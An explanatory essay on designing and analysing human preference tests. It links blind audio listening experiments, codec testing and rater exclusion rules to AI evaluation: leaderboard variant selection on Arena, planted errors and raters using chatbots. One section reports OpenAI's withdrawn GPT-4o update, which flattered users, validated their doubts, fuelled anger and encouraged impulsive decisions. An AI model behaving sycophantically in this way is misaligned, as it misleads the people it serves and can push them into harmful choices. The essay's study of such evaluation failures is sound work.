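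When two systems are about evenly matched and raters can't declare a tie, the correlation between two raters is $\rho = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of comparisons in which they choose the same answer. OpenAI's professional graders agreed in 71 percent of comparisons. Rounding to 70 percent gives $\rho = 0.4$.

Suppose a tester wants 780 comparisons and has five people judge each of 156 prompts. The formula gives

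$$\frac{780}{1+4\times0.4} = 300$$

so the study is worth only 300 independent comparisons. Hiring more raters helps less and less. Even with an unlimited number of them, 156 prompts would be worth no more than $156/0.4 = 390$ comparisons, because the particular prompts may happen to suit one system.

The tester could avoid this loss with the same number of judgements by using one rater for each of 780 prompts. A second rater on perhaps 100 of the prompts would be enough to estimate agreement. If prompts are scarce, as with difficult legal cases that take an expert days to write, the tester may have to use several raters for each and accept a wider margin of error.

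Judgements from one rater are related too. If ten people supply all 780, and three of them strongly prefer short answers, the result depends heavily on who those ten are. An analyst can allow for this by resampling. A computer draws prompts and raters at random from those in the study, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the win rate from all the judgements that belong to them. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives a more realistic margin of error than treating every judgement as independent.

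### Order

Raters who can't decide may habitually pick the answer on the left, or the one they read last. Suppose two systems are equally good, and raters can't decide in 20 percent of comparisons and always pick the left answer in those cases. If system A is always on the left, it will win 60 percent of the time. With enough comparisons, this false lead would become highly statistically significant.

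The solution is to put each system on the left equally often. It is best to show half of each prompt's raters one order and half the other, as Banks and the colleague did with each piece of music. If a prompt has only one rater, a computer can assign the order at random while keeping the overall totals equal.

Balancing the presentation order cancels raters' habit of favouring one position, but not the noise that habit adds. If A wins 60 percent of the time when raters have a real preference, and they are undecided in 20 percent of comparisons, the undecided judgements split evenly and pull A's overall win rate down to 58 percent.

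Raters also shouldn't know about the balance, because a listener who knows that exactly four of eight trials contain a change can work out the last answer by counting. Atkinson thought a long run of identical trials would make people stop trusting their ears, so he threw out any random sequence in which six or seven of the seven trials were the same. Balancing across a large group of raters, and leaving each person's sequence random, mostly avoids both problems.

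### Ties

Atkinson's listeners had to answer "same" or "different" on every trial. Forcing a choice makes sense in a detection test, but in a preference test it mostly adds noise.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs and prefer A in 330, prefer B in 270, and call 400 a tie. Leaving out the ties gives A a win rate of 55 percent, while counting each tie as half a win gives 53 percent. The statistical evidence is the same either way, because a tie doesn't favour either system. A lead of 60 among the 600 decided pairs would arise by chance about 1.4 percent of the time.

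If the form had forced a choice and the 400 ties had split evenly, A would have won 530 of 1,000. Chance alone would produce a result at least that uneven, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time, so the same preferences would no longer count as significant. The tester should decide in advance how to treat ties and report how many there were. A win rate of 55 percent that leaves out the ties could mislead a reader who doesn't know that 40 percent of the raters had no preference.

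A tie button lets careless raters avoid comparing the outputs, so a sudden rise in one person's ties is a reason to check that person's work.

### Comparing a system with itself

Identical pairs show how people answer when there is no difference to judge. In 1978 the British manufacturer Quad asked listeners whether they preferred A, preferred B or had no preference. According to Nousaine, listeners still expressed a preference 35 percent of the time when A and B were the same amplifier. Without those trials, a tester might have assumed that every stated preference was real.

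Two copies of one text don't work as well, because readers can see that the words match. A better check is to have one AI system answer each prompt twice and treat the two sets of answers as if they came from different systems. Raters may have good reasons to prefer one answer in a particular pair, but neither set should win overall. If one wins by more than the margin of error, something is wrong with the order, the display or the analysis. Repeating the check several times would also show whether the results vary more than the calculated margin of error.

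Researchers led by the AI company Cohere ran this kind of check on the public ranking LMArena, now called Arena. In March 2025 they entered the same small model twice under different names without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used that result in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a wider criticism of the site. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model there and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The top score in a large group is partly luck, so a developer who does this has the same problem as Atkinson had with his keen-eared observers.

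In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. On the scale such rankings normally use, a 50-point lead means a win rate of about 57 percent.

Arena replied that the gain from luck is much smaller, around 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. It also pointed out that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical response, objected that the original simulation mixed variants that scored higher by luck with variants that people liked better.

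Both sides had a stake in the argument. Cohere enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business now has annualized revenue of $100 million.

A rough calculation supports Arena on how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 independent votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a win rate (its typical random error) is about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the ranking's scale. The luckiest of 50 equally good variants will score on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Fewer votes make the error larger. The identical models' scores had standard errors of about 11 points, and with errors that large, the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points on average.

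New votes correct this, as new trials do for listeners. In its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, LMArena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By April 2026, Arena was marking any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the model had enough new votes.

How well this works depends on whether the old votes still count toward the score. If a score combines 3,000 lucky votes with 2,000 fresh ones, 60 percent of the lucky gain remains. A score based only on the fresh votes would contain none of it.

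New votes don't remove the other part of the gain, because a variant that pleases the site's visitors more than the other 26 will go on pleasing them. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the visitors' choices measure what other users need. But a developer who uses these votes to choose among many variants may also be selecting for length, cheerfulness or emoji.

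Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on the number of variants, perhaps three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Arena answered that any developer may test as many as its capacity allows. But Singh and colleagues saw no university laboratories testing privately, and suspected that only some developers knew they could. Publishing all the scores would at least let readers see whether a top-ranked model was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

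Developers can also train on conversations collected from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related automatic test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model judged that test instead of Arena's human voters, so the size of the effect on the public ranking is unknown. If such training does raise a model's rank, more votes from the same visitors won't show whether the model has improved for anyone else.

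## Checking that the test and its raters could have found a fault

Collecting more judgements makes a tester less likely to miss a small difference by chance. But it doesn't help if the recordings never contained the difference, or if nobody on the panel would recognise it. So "no difference found" means little until the tester has shown that the same test, with the same people, can detect a known difference, called a positive control.

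### A test of high-resolution audio

A CD stores 44,100 measurements of the sound every second, each with 16 bits of precision. This rate limits the highest frequency to about 22 kilohertz, a little above what most people can hear. The number of bits determines how quiet a sound can be before noise covers it. Two later disc formats, Super Audio CD (SACD) and DVD-Audio, go beyond both limits, and audio magazines said they sounded obviously better.

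Meyer and Moran (2007), in *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop*, tested that claim. They played high-resolution discs and sent a copy of the signal through a CD recorder, which reduced it to CD quality. Listeners used an ABX comparator to switch between the two. The tests ran for about a year in several rooms, including a mastering studio, with audiophiles, recording engineers and students of recording. The listeners gave 276 correct answers in 554 trials, or 49.8 percent. The best individual score was eight out of ten.

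Meyer and Moran also ran a brief check with no music playing and the volume turned up by 14 decibels. Two listeners each identified the CD version ten times out of ten by its faint hiss, although one had doubted that he could hear it. This shows that the comparator worked and that the CD recorder was in the circuit. But music at that volume was unpleasantly and often unbearably loud, and hearing hiss in a silent room is a different task from noticing a subtle change in an orchestra at normal volume. A positive control is most informative when it resembles the difference being tested and is about as hard to detect.

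Meyer and Moran accepted that a negative result can't prove a difference inaudible, but argued that the burden of proof had shifted to anyone who claimed to hear one. They also noticed that nearly all the high-resolution discs sounded better than most CDs. They attributed this to more careful engineering and less dynamic-range compression, since the discs sounded just as good when the signal passed through the CD recorder. Reviewers could therefore have been right that the discs sounded better but wrong to credit the higher resolution.

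### Whether the discs contained anything to hear

*A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) sets out the main objections to this test. Some of the music may not have been recorded in high resolution. Engineers may have filtered out the highest frequencies when they prepared the discs, and SACD players typically filter out part of that range too. Listeners did different numbers of trials on different equipment, usually without training. Meyer and Moran answered that they had not set out to do a rigorous statistical study.

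The missing content matters less to someone deciding whether to buy SACDs, because the discs in the shops have the same limitations. Reiss acknowledges that the test was meant to be close to ordinary home listening. But a disc without any content beyond CD quality can't help to show whether people can hear such content.

BS.1116, the ITU's procedure for testing barely audible faults, requires testers to search for "critical" material, meaning recordings that strain the particular system being tested, and to repeat the search for every system. Before they accept a finding of no difference, they must show that poor material or some other weakness in the experiment didn't cause it.

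Reiss also found oddly few high scores. If 55 people guess ten times each, about nine should get at least seven right, but only three people did. So few high scores would occur by luck about once in 100 such tests. However, the calculation assumes that everyone did ten trials, and 70 percent is harder to reach by luck in a longer series. Listeners who weren't audiophiles or professionals got only 30 out of 87, which is also surprisingly low. Either this group was unlucky, or some of them heard a difference and attached it to the wrong version, or something went wrong with the test.

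### Pooling 18 experiments

Reiss combined the results of 18 experiments on high-resolution audio, including Meyer and Moran's, with more than 400 participants. The participants were right in 6,736 of 12,645 trials, or 53.3 percent. A listener who knew the answer in one trial out of 15 and guessed in the rest would do about as well. The effect is small, but guessing would almost never produce it in so many trials. The average of the participants' individual scores was 52.7 percent, excluding Meyer and Moran's test for lack of data.

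Meyer and Moran's result doesn't contradict this, because its 95 percent confidence interval, about 46 to 54 percent, includes Reiss's figure. If their listeners' true accuracy had been 53.3 percent, a test with 554 trials would have failed to reach statistical significance a little more than half the time, which is a high risk of a Type 2 error.

Trained listeners did much better than untrained ones, who were only slightly better than chance. Reiss counted listeners as trained if the researchers had explained what to listen for, played them examples, or let them practise and told them their results. Nobody assigned listeners to training at random, and many of the experiments with training also used longer excerpts or longer pauses, so training may not explain the whole gap.

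Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing* reports that some critics said Reiss had cherry-picked the experiments. The published selection doesn't look arbitrary. Reiss searched 80 references, found at least 21 experiments that directly tested whether people could hear the difference, and dropped three because their results weren't reported in a usable form. Unpublished work is a more serious concern, because small experiments that found nothing were scarce, as they would be if researchers hadn't published them. Much of this imbalance disappeared when Reiss looked at trained and untrained listeners separately, though that doesn't rule out missing studies.

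Another concern is what the listeners heard. Three of the experiments reduced the number of bits without adding dither, a small amount of random noise that engineers normally use to prevent distortion. Listeners may have heard distortion that a properly made CD wouldn't have. Two other experiments, by Jackson and colleagues, tested the filters used in converting to CD quality, and they supplied a large share of the correct answers. Reiss's published totals show how much the result depends on these five:

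| Experiments included | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 12,645 | 53.3% |
| Without the three that used no dither | 12,177 | 53.0% |
| Also without the two by Jackson and colleagues | 9,777 | 51.6% |

Even the lowest figure is higher than expected from guessing, if the trials were independent. But the difference is now so small that minor flaws in a few experiments could explain it.

In a later experiment, in 2019, Yuki Fukuda and Shunsuke Ishimitsu of Hiroshima City University used sounds chosen to make a difference easier to hear. They played white noise and very short clicks to seven young listeners in a room without echoes. The listeners compared versions with 48,000, 96,000 and 192,000 measurements per second. Stereophile reports that all but one of the ABX comparisons gave a statistically significant result, and that the clicks played over loudspeakers gave the clearest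 results. This is evidence that some people can hear the difference under favourable conditions, but not that anyone would notice it in music.

Some listeners probably can tell high-resolution sound from CD quality when they know what to listen for and the material makes the difference audible. Meyer and Moran's test was unlikely to detect such a small effect, but it is good evidence against the obvious improvement that the magazines had described.

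### The tone that Swedish Radio missed

In 1990 and 1991, Swedish Radio tested codecs for digital broadcasting and missed a fault that was easy to hear. The tests used the procedure that later became BS.1116. About 60 expert listeners made more than 20,000 blind judgements, and the broadcaster announced that two codecs were good enough. Bart Locanthi, who chaired an Audio Engineering Society committee on such systems, then listened informally to a tape of processed music and almost immediately heard a steady tone at 1.5 kilohertz. When he told Swedish Radio, people there could hear it too. They were surprised to have missed it, and explained that he "knew what to listen for".

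Robert Harley told this story in Stereophile's *The AES Workshop on Data Compression* (1992). Locanthi couldn't attend the workshop and had sent a recorded talk. The talk was missing from the tapes of the event, so Harley wrote from memory and notes. Mitchell's *"Low bit-rate" coding*, also in Stereophile, describes "false tones" that all the listening panels had missed. Both reports relied on Locanthi, and nobody at Swedish Radio appears to have published an account of the tone, so the story has no independent confirmation.

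Some details that would help explain the miss are also unclear. Mitchell says Locanthi's tape held samples from the listening tests. In a 2008 version of the story, *The Blind (Mis-) Leading the Blind* in The Absolute Sound, Harley says Swedish Radio sent the tape after announcing its decision. If the tape contained different music or a later version of the codec, the panels may never have had the chance to hear the tone.

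Harley's explanation is that blind tests "fundamentally distort the listening process", and at face value the comparison between Locanthi and the panels supports him. Locanthi knew he was hearing a codec and heard the tone, while the panels listened blind and missed it. Nobody had told either of them about a tone.

But Locanthi is famous in this argument because he heard the tone. The codec's developers presumably listened to it many times, knowing what it was, and either missed the tone or didn't think it worth fixing, so knowing the product's identity evidently wasn't enough to get the fault fixed. Locanthi was also an expert in digital audio, had no form to fill in, and could listen for anything he liked. Any of these differences could have mattered more than whether he listened blind.

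People at Swedish Radio could hear the tone once Locanthi had described it, which suggests that the panels had missed it because nobody had told them what to listen for. But a suggestion can also make people hear things that aren't there, so a cautious tester would confirm such a report by measurement, which is easy for a steady tone at a known frequency.

The way the panels reported their judgements may also have hidden the fault. If three of 60 listeners heard the whistle and took off a full grade for it, the average would fall by only 0.05, and a form that collects only grades has no place to describe the whistle. Atkinson drew a more modest lesson than Harley in Stereophile, that a null result means only that nobody could detect a difference under the conditions of that experiment.

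An experiment could decide between these explanations by randomly dividing listeners into four groups. Half the listeners would know which version was the codec's and half wouldn't, and half of each would first hear an example of the tone. If blind testing makes listeners less sensitive, the blind groups would miss the tone more often than the others, with or without the example. If people need to know what to listen for, hearing the example would help them detect the tone much more than knowing which version was the codec's.

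### Whether quick switching or long listening finds more

Tom Nousaine's *Flying Blind* bears on Harley's claim. He repeated the earlier trial with sealed distortion boxes, but used compact discs of Joan Baez singing "Diamonds and Rust" instead. Some discs were exact copies, and others had 4 percent distortion added. Sixteen audiophiles each took one disc home and decided whether it was clean. Although they could use their own equipment and take as long as they wanted, which was three weeks on average and 13 weeks at most, only ten of them were right.

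Nousaine then tested the man who had kept a disc longest and had called a distorted one clean. After ten minutes of practice with much stronger distortion, he did three series of 16 ABX trials, comparing clean and distorted versions:

| What he listened to | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The whole song | 7 |
| A repeated 25-second passage | 12 |
| A repeated 6-second passage | 16 |

Guessing would produce a perfect score about once in 65,000 attempts, so a blind test with a switch hadn't stopped him from hearing the distortion. The rest of the comparison is less certain. He did the series in that order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. At home he used his own system and had no clean copy to switch to, while in the ABX test he wore earphones and could always switch between both versions. The home trial was also too small to rule out a moderate ability to hear the distortion,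 because each person gave only one answer.

Other evidence favours longer listening. In Reiss's analysis, people were right 57 percent of the time in experiments with excerpts or pauses of at least 30 seconds, and 52 percent with shorter ones. Reiss calls this only suggestive, partly because many of the experiments with long excerpts also trained their listeners. Thomas Lund and Aki Mäkivirta, researchers at the loudspeaker maker Genelec, argue that people consciously take in very little of what reaches their ears. According to Stereophile's *Slow Listening*, they estimate that getting to know a room and its equipment takes at least a week of full-time listening. Their argument is based on perception research, and they don't report an experiment in which long listening beat quick switching.

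Both sides may be partly right, because finding an unknown fault is different from confirming a suspected one. Someone who uses a product for a long time hears many kinds of music through it and may come across a passage that exposes a problem. Repeating six seconds of that passage is then a very sensitive way to check whether the problem is real.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

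The automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Employees with long experience of designing the model's behaviour had also tried it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these misgivings and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

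None of the checks that could block a release measured sycophancy, even though researchers at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test validly measured what those users liked, but people may like being flattered. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the same result. Training may also have contributed, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

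Time mattered for GPT-4o's flattery in a way that it didn't for Nousaine's distortion. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One flattering answer may be pleasant, but a month of them may lead someone into a bad decision. A side-by-side comparison can show that one answer is more flattering than another, but not how prolonged flattery affects people.

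Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automatic tests and the A/B test overrule its testers' vibe checks. He was writing in hindsight, though, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have misgivings about updates that turn out well. Suppose that four of 40 updates have a serious fault, and that testers warn about three of those and nine of the 36 good ones. Only three of their 12 warnings would be correct, so a company that obeyed them all would stop three bad updates but also hold back nine good ones.

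A better response is to find out what the testers noticed and then test for it. The testers could collect the answers that bothered them and say what was wrong with each. If several answers endorsed a bad idea, the developer could write a few hundred requests in which the user is mistaken or about to do something harmful, and have the old and new versions answer them. Raters who don't know which version wrote which answer would mark whether each answer endorsed the mistake or the harmful plan. If the new version did so more often, the developer would have measured a fault that the testers had only sensed.

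Open-ended inspection by experts adds to controlled rating because an expert with no form can notice a whistle or an odd tone that nobody expected, while a rating form covers only the questions somebody thought of in advance. The expert may be wrong, so a controlled test is still needed to show whether the fault is real and how common it is. Since the withdrawal, OpenAI has added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases based on such qualitative warnings, even when the A/B results look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates before release.

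### Planting a fault in a listening test

When a codec may be so good that nobody can hear its faults, the ITU suggests adding trials at unpredictable points in the test. These trials use anchors, which are recordings with faults that expert listeners are known to detect and inexpert listeners are not. If every listener identifies the anchors, the panel was skilled enough and the equipment and room were good enough. A failure to hear any difference between the codec and the original is then evidence that the codec is transparent. If some listeners miss the anchors, the tester has to replace those listeners, fix anything else that may have made the test insensitive, and run it again.

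In the Swedish tests, an anchor with a quiet added tone would have shown whether the panels could notice one, but the tester would first have had to think of tones as a possible fault. Positive controls show whether a test can detect the kinds of fault that somebody chose to plant. To find other kinds, the tester still depends on people like Locanthi.

### Which listeners a tester may exclude

Planted items also give testers a fair reason to leave out a listener's ratings. For MUSHRA, the ITU tells testers to exclude anyone who gives the hidden original less than 90 out of 100 on more than 15 percent of the items, or gives the 7-kilohertz anchor more than 90 on more than 15 percent. In a test with 20 items, a listener is excluded for making four mistakes of the same kind. If more than a quarter of the listeners give the anchor over 90 on the same item, the filter probably did little to that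 recording, and the tester shouldn't count those ratings as mistakes.

BS.1116 has no fixed threshold. The analyst asks whether a listener's difference grades (codec minus hidden original) are clearly below zero on average. With $n$ trials, an average of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A listener with 16 trials, an average of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8 has a $t$ of −2.0. Someone who was guessing would get −1.75 or lower only 5 percent of the time, so the analyst keeps this listener. A listener with an average of −0.2 and the same spread has a $t$ of −1.0, so the analyst excludes them. The analyst should leave obvious faults out of the calculation, because almost anyone can hear those, so including them would make an unskilled listener look skilled.

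This rule is risky when the codec may be transparent. If 40 people grade a perfect codec by guessing, about two will pass because they happened to grade the codec below the original. An analyst who kept only those two would report an audible fault that doesn't exist. Planted anchors solve this problem because the analyst can choose listeners by their grades for the anchors and then use those listeners' grades for the codec.

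The ITU forbids excluding listeners because their grades differ from the average. It calls this "never justifiable", since the unusual listener may be the one who hears the fault. The rule protects even someone who correctly identifies the codec every time and gives it the lowest possible grade. If the results look suspicious afterwards, the only remedy is to repeat the whole experiment with new listeners. Under the MUSHRA rules, a tester may investigate an unusual grade and ask the listener about it, but may remove it only if it proves to be an error, such as an equipment failure. The tester must always publish the exclusion rule used, so that readers can judge it.

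### Filtering raters by agreement with the majority

The ITU forbids dropping raters because they disagree with the majority too often, but projects that buy ratings from crowd workers commonly do it. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove the best ones.

Suppose that ten people each judge 100 pairs of answers for accuracy. In 70 pairs the more polished answer is also the accurate one, and in the other 30 it contains an error. Seven people choose by polish, two check the facts, and one clicks at random. The majority always chooses the polished answer. The tester also plants some pairs in which a polished answer has a known error and a plain one is correct:

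| Raters | Agreement with the majority | Planted pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Seven who choose by polish | 100% | 0% |
| Two who check the facts | 70% | 100% |
| One who clicks at random | about 50% | about 50% |

A tester who required 80 percent agreement would dismiss the two raters who check facts, along with the one who clicks at random. The remaining seven would agree on every pair and be wrong about 30 of the 100. If the tester used the planted pairs instead, they would keep the two who check facts and learn that most of the panel needed training or replacing.

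Planted errors can't show whether a rater is a good judge of taste. A rater who disagrees with the majority about which of two greetings is friendlier hasn't made a mistake, and neither that disagreement nor a planted error gives a tester reason to exclude them. The tester can still check whether the rater follows the instructions and makes the same choice when a pair is repeated.

### A worked example with planted errors

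Suppose a developer wants to know how often an AI model makes mistakes when it summarises rental contracts. A lawyer checks 24 summaries against their contracts and confirms that they are correct, then puts one error into each of 12 and leaves the other 12 unchanged. One now gives the notice period as one month instead of three, another makes the tenant responsible for a repair that the landlord must pay for, and a third leaves out a fee. All 24 are mixed at random with the summaries under test, and the raters mark each summary as correct or faulty without knowing which ones were planted.

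Four raters might do as follows:

| Rater | Planted errors caught, of 12 | Correct summaries passed, of 12 | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Suspicious | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Hurried | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Guessing | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The test needs the 12 unchanged summaries because a rater can catch every error by calling almost everything faulty, as the suspicious rater did. Only the careful rater reached the pass mark of 17. Someone who guesses has about a 3 percent chance of reaching it, while a rater who is right 80 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance.

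The planted errors also help the developer interpret a clean result. Suppose that the raters who passed go through 100 new summaries, one rater to each, and find no errors at all. If a share $p$ of the model's summaries contain an error and raters catch a share $c$ of errors, the chance of finding none is $(1-pc)^{100}$. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

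| Share of planted errors that raters caught | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 9.8% |

If raters catch only three errors in ten, the model could be wrong in almost one summary out of ten and the raters might still find no errors. A developer who had planted no errors couldn't tell which row applied.

The weakest part of the method is the calculation's assumption that the model's own errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. A wrong date is easy to plant and easy to check, unlike the selective quotations that misled people in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The lawyer should base some of the planted errors on real mistakes from earlier versions of the model, write them in the model's usual style, and include subtle errors as well as obvious ones. If the study compares two models, each needs its own planted errors, because otherwise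 the model whose mistakes are more convincing will appear to make fewer.

Raters also talk to one another and remember what they have seen, so the developer should replace the planted summaries regularly. After the ratings are collected, the developer has to remove the planted summaries from the data so that it doesn't report deliberate mistakes as the model's own or accidentally train a model on them.

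### Raters who secretly use AI

A rater can pass these checks by pasting the contract and the summary into a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. Researchers have tried disabling copy and paste, showing the questions as images, and telling people not to use AI. These measures may reduce AI use, but they don't end it. The 34 percent figure applies to written answers, and raters who only click on a choice may use AI more or less often.

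AI advice can change people's ratings even when they make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. The researchers then used those labels as an answer key for testing the model. Because workers had adopted its suggestions, the model scored as much as 0.56 higher on some labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it did against a key made by people who had seen no suggestions.

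Software that detects AI writing can't help when workers only click A or B. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose comparing workers' choices with one another and with an AI model's. If the model and two workers all choose A, the workers may both have read the answers or both have asked a chatbot, so their agreement is weak evidence that they read the answers themselves. If both workers choose B instead, they have probably noticed something in the answers that the model missed. The method therefore gives workers credit only for agreement that the model's choices don't explain. It needs neither an answer key nor training data, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it works under certain assumptions about how workers cheat.

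Unlike a filter based on the majority, this scoring doesn't reward workers who all copied the same chatbot, but it needs labels from a model similar to the one they used. It could also underrate an honest worker who shares most of the model's opinions.

How much secret AI use matters depends on the task. If the task is to find wrong notice periods, a rater with a good chatbot may catch more of them than one without, and the developer could allow chatbots and use planted errors to measure how well rater and chatbot do together. If the task is to say which explanation people find clearer, a chatbot's choice is worthless as evidence, however many planted errors it catches. The developer could have a random sample of raters do the same task in a supervised room without access to AI. If their choices differ noticeably from those made at home, the developer should investigate before training a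 model on the home ratings.
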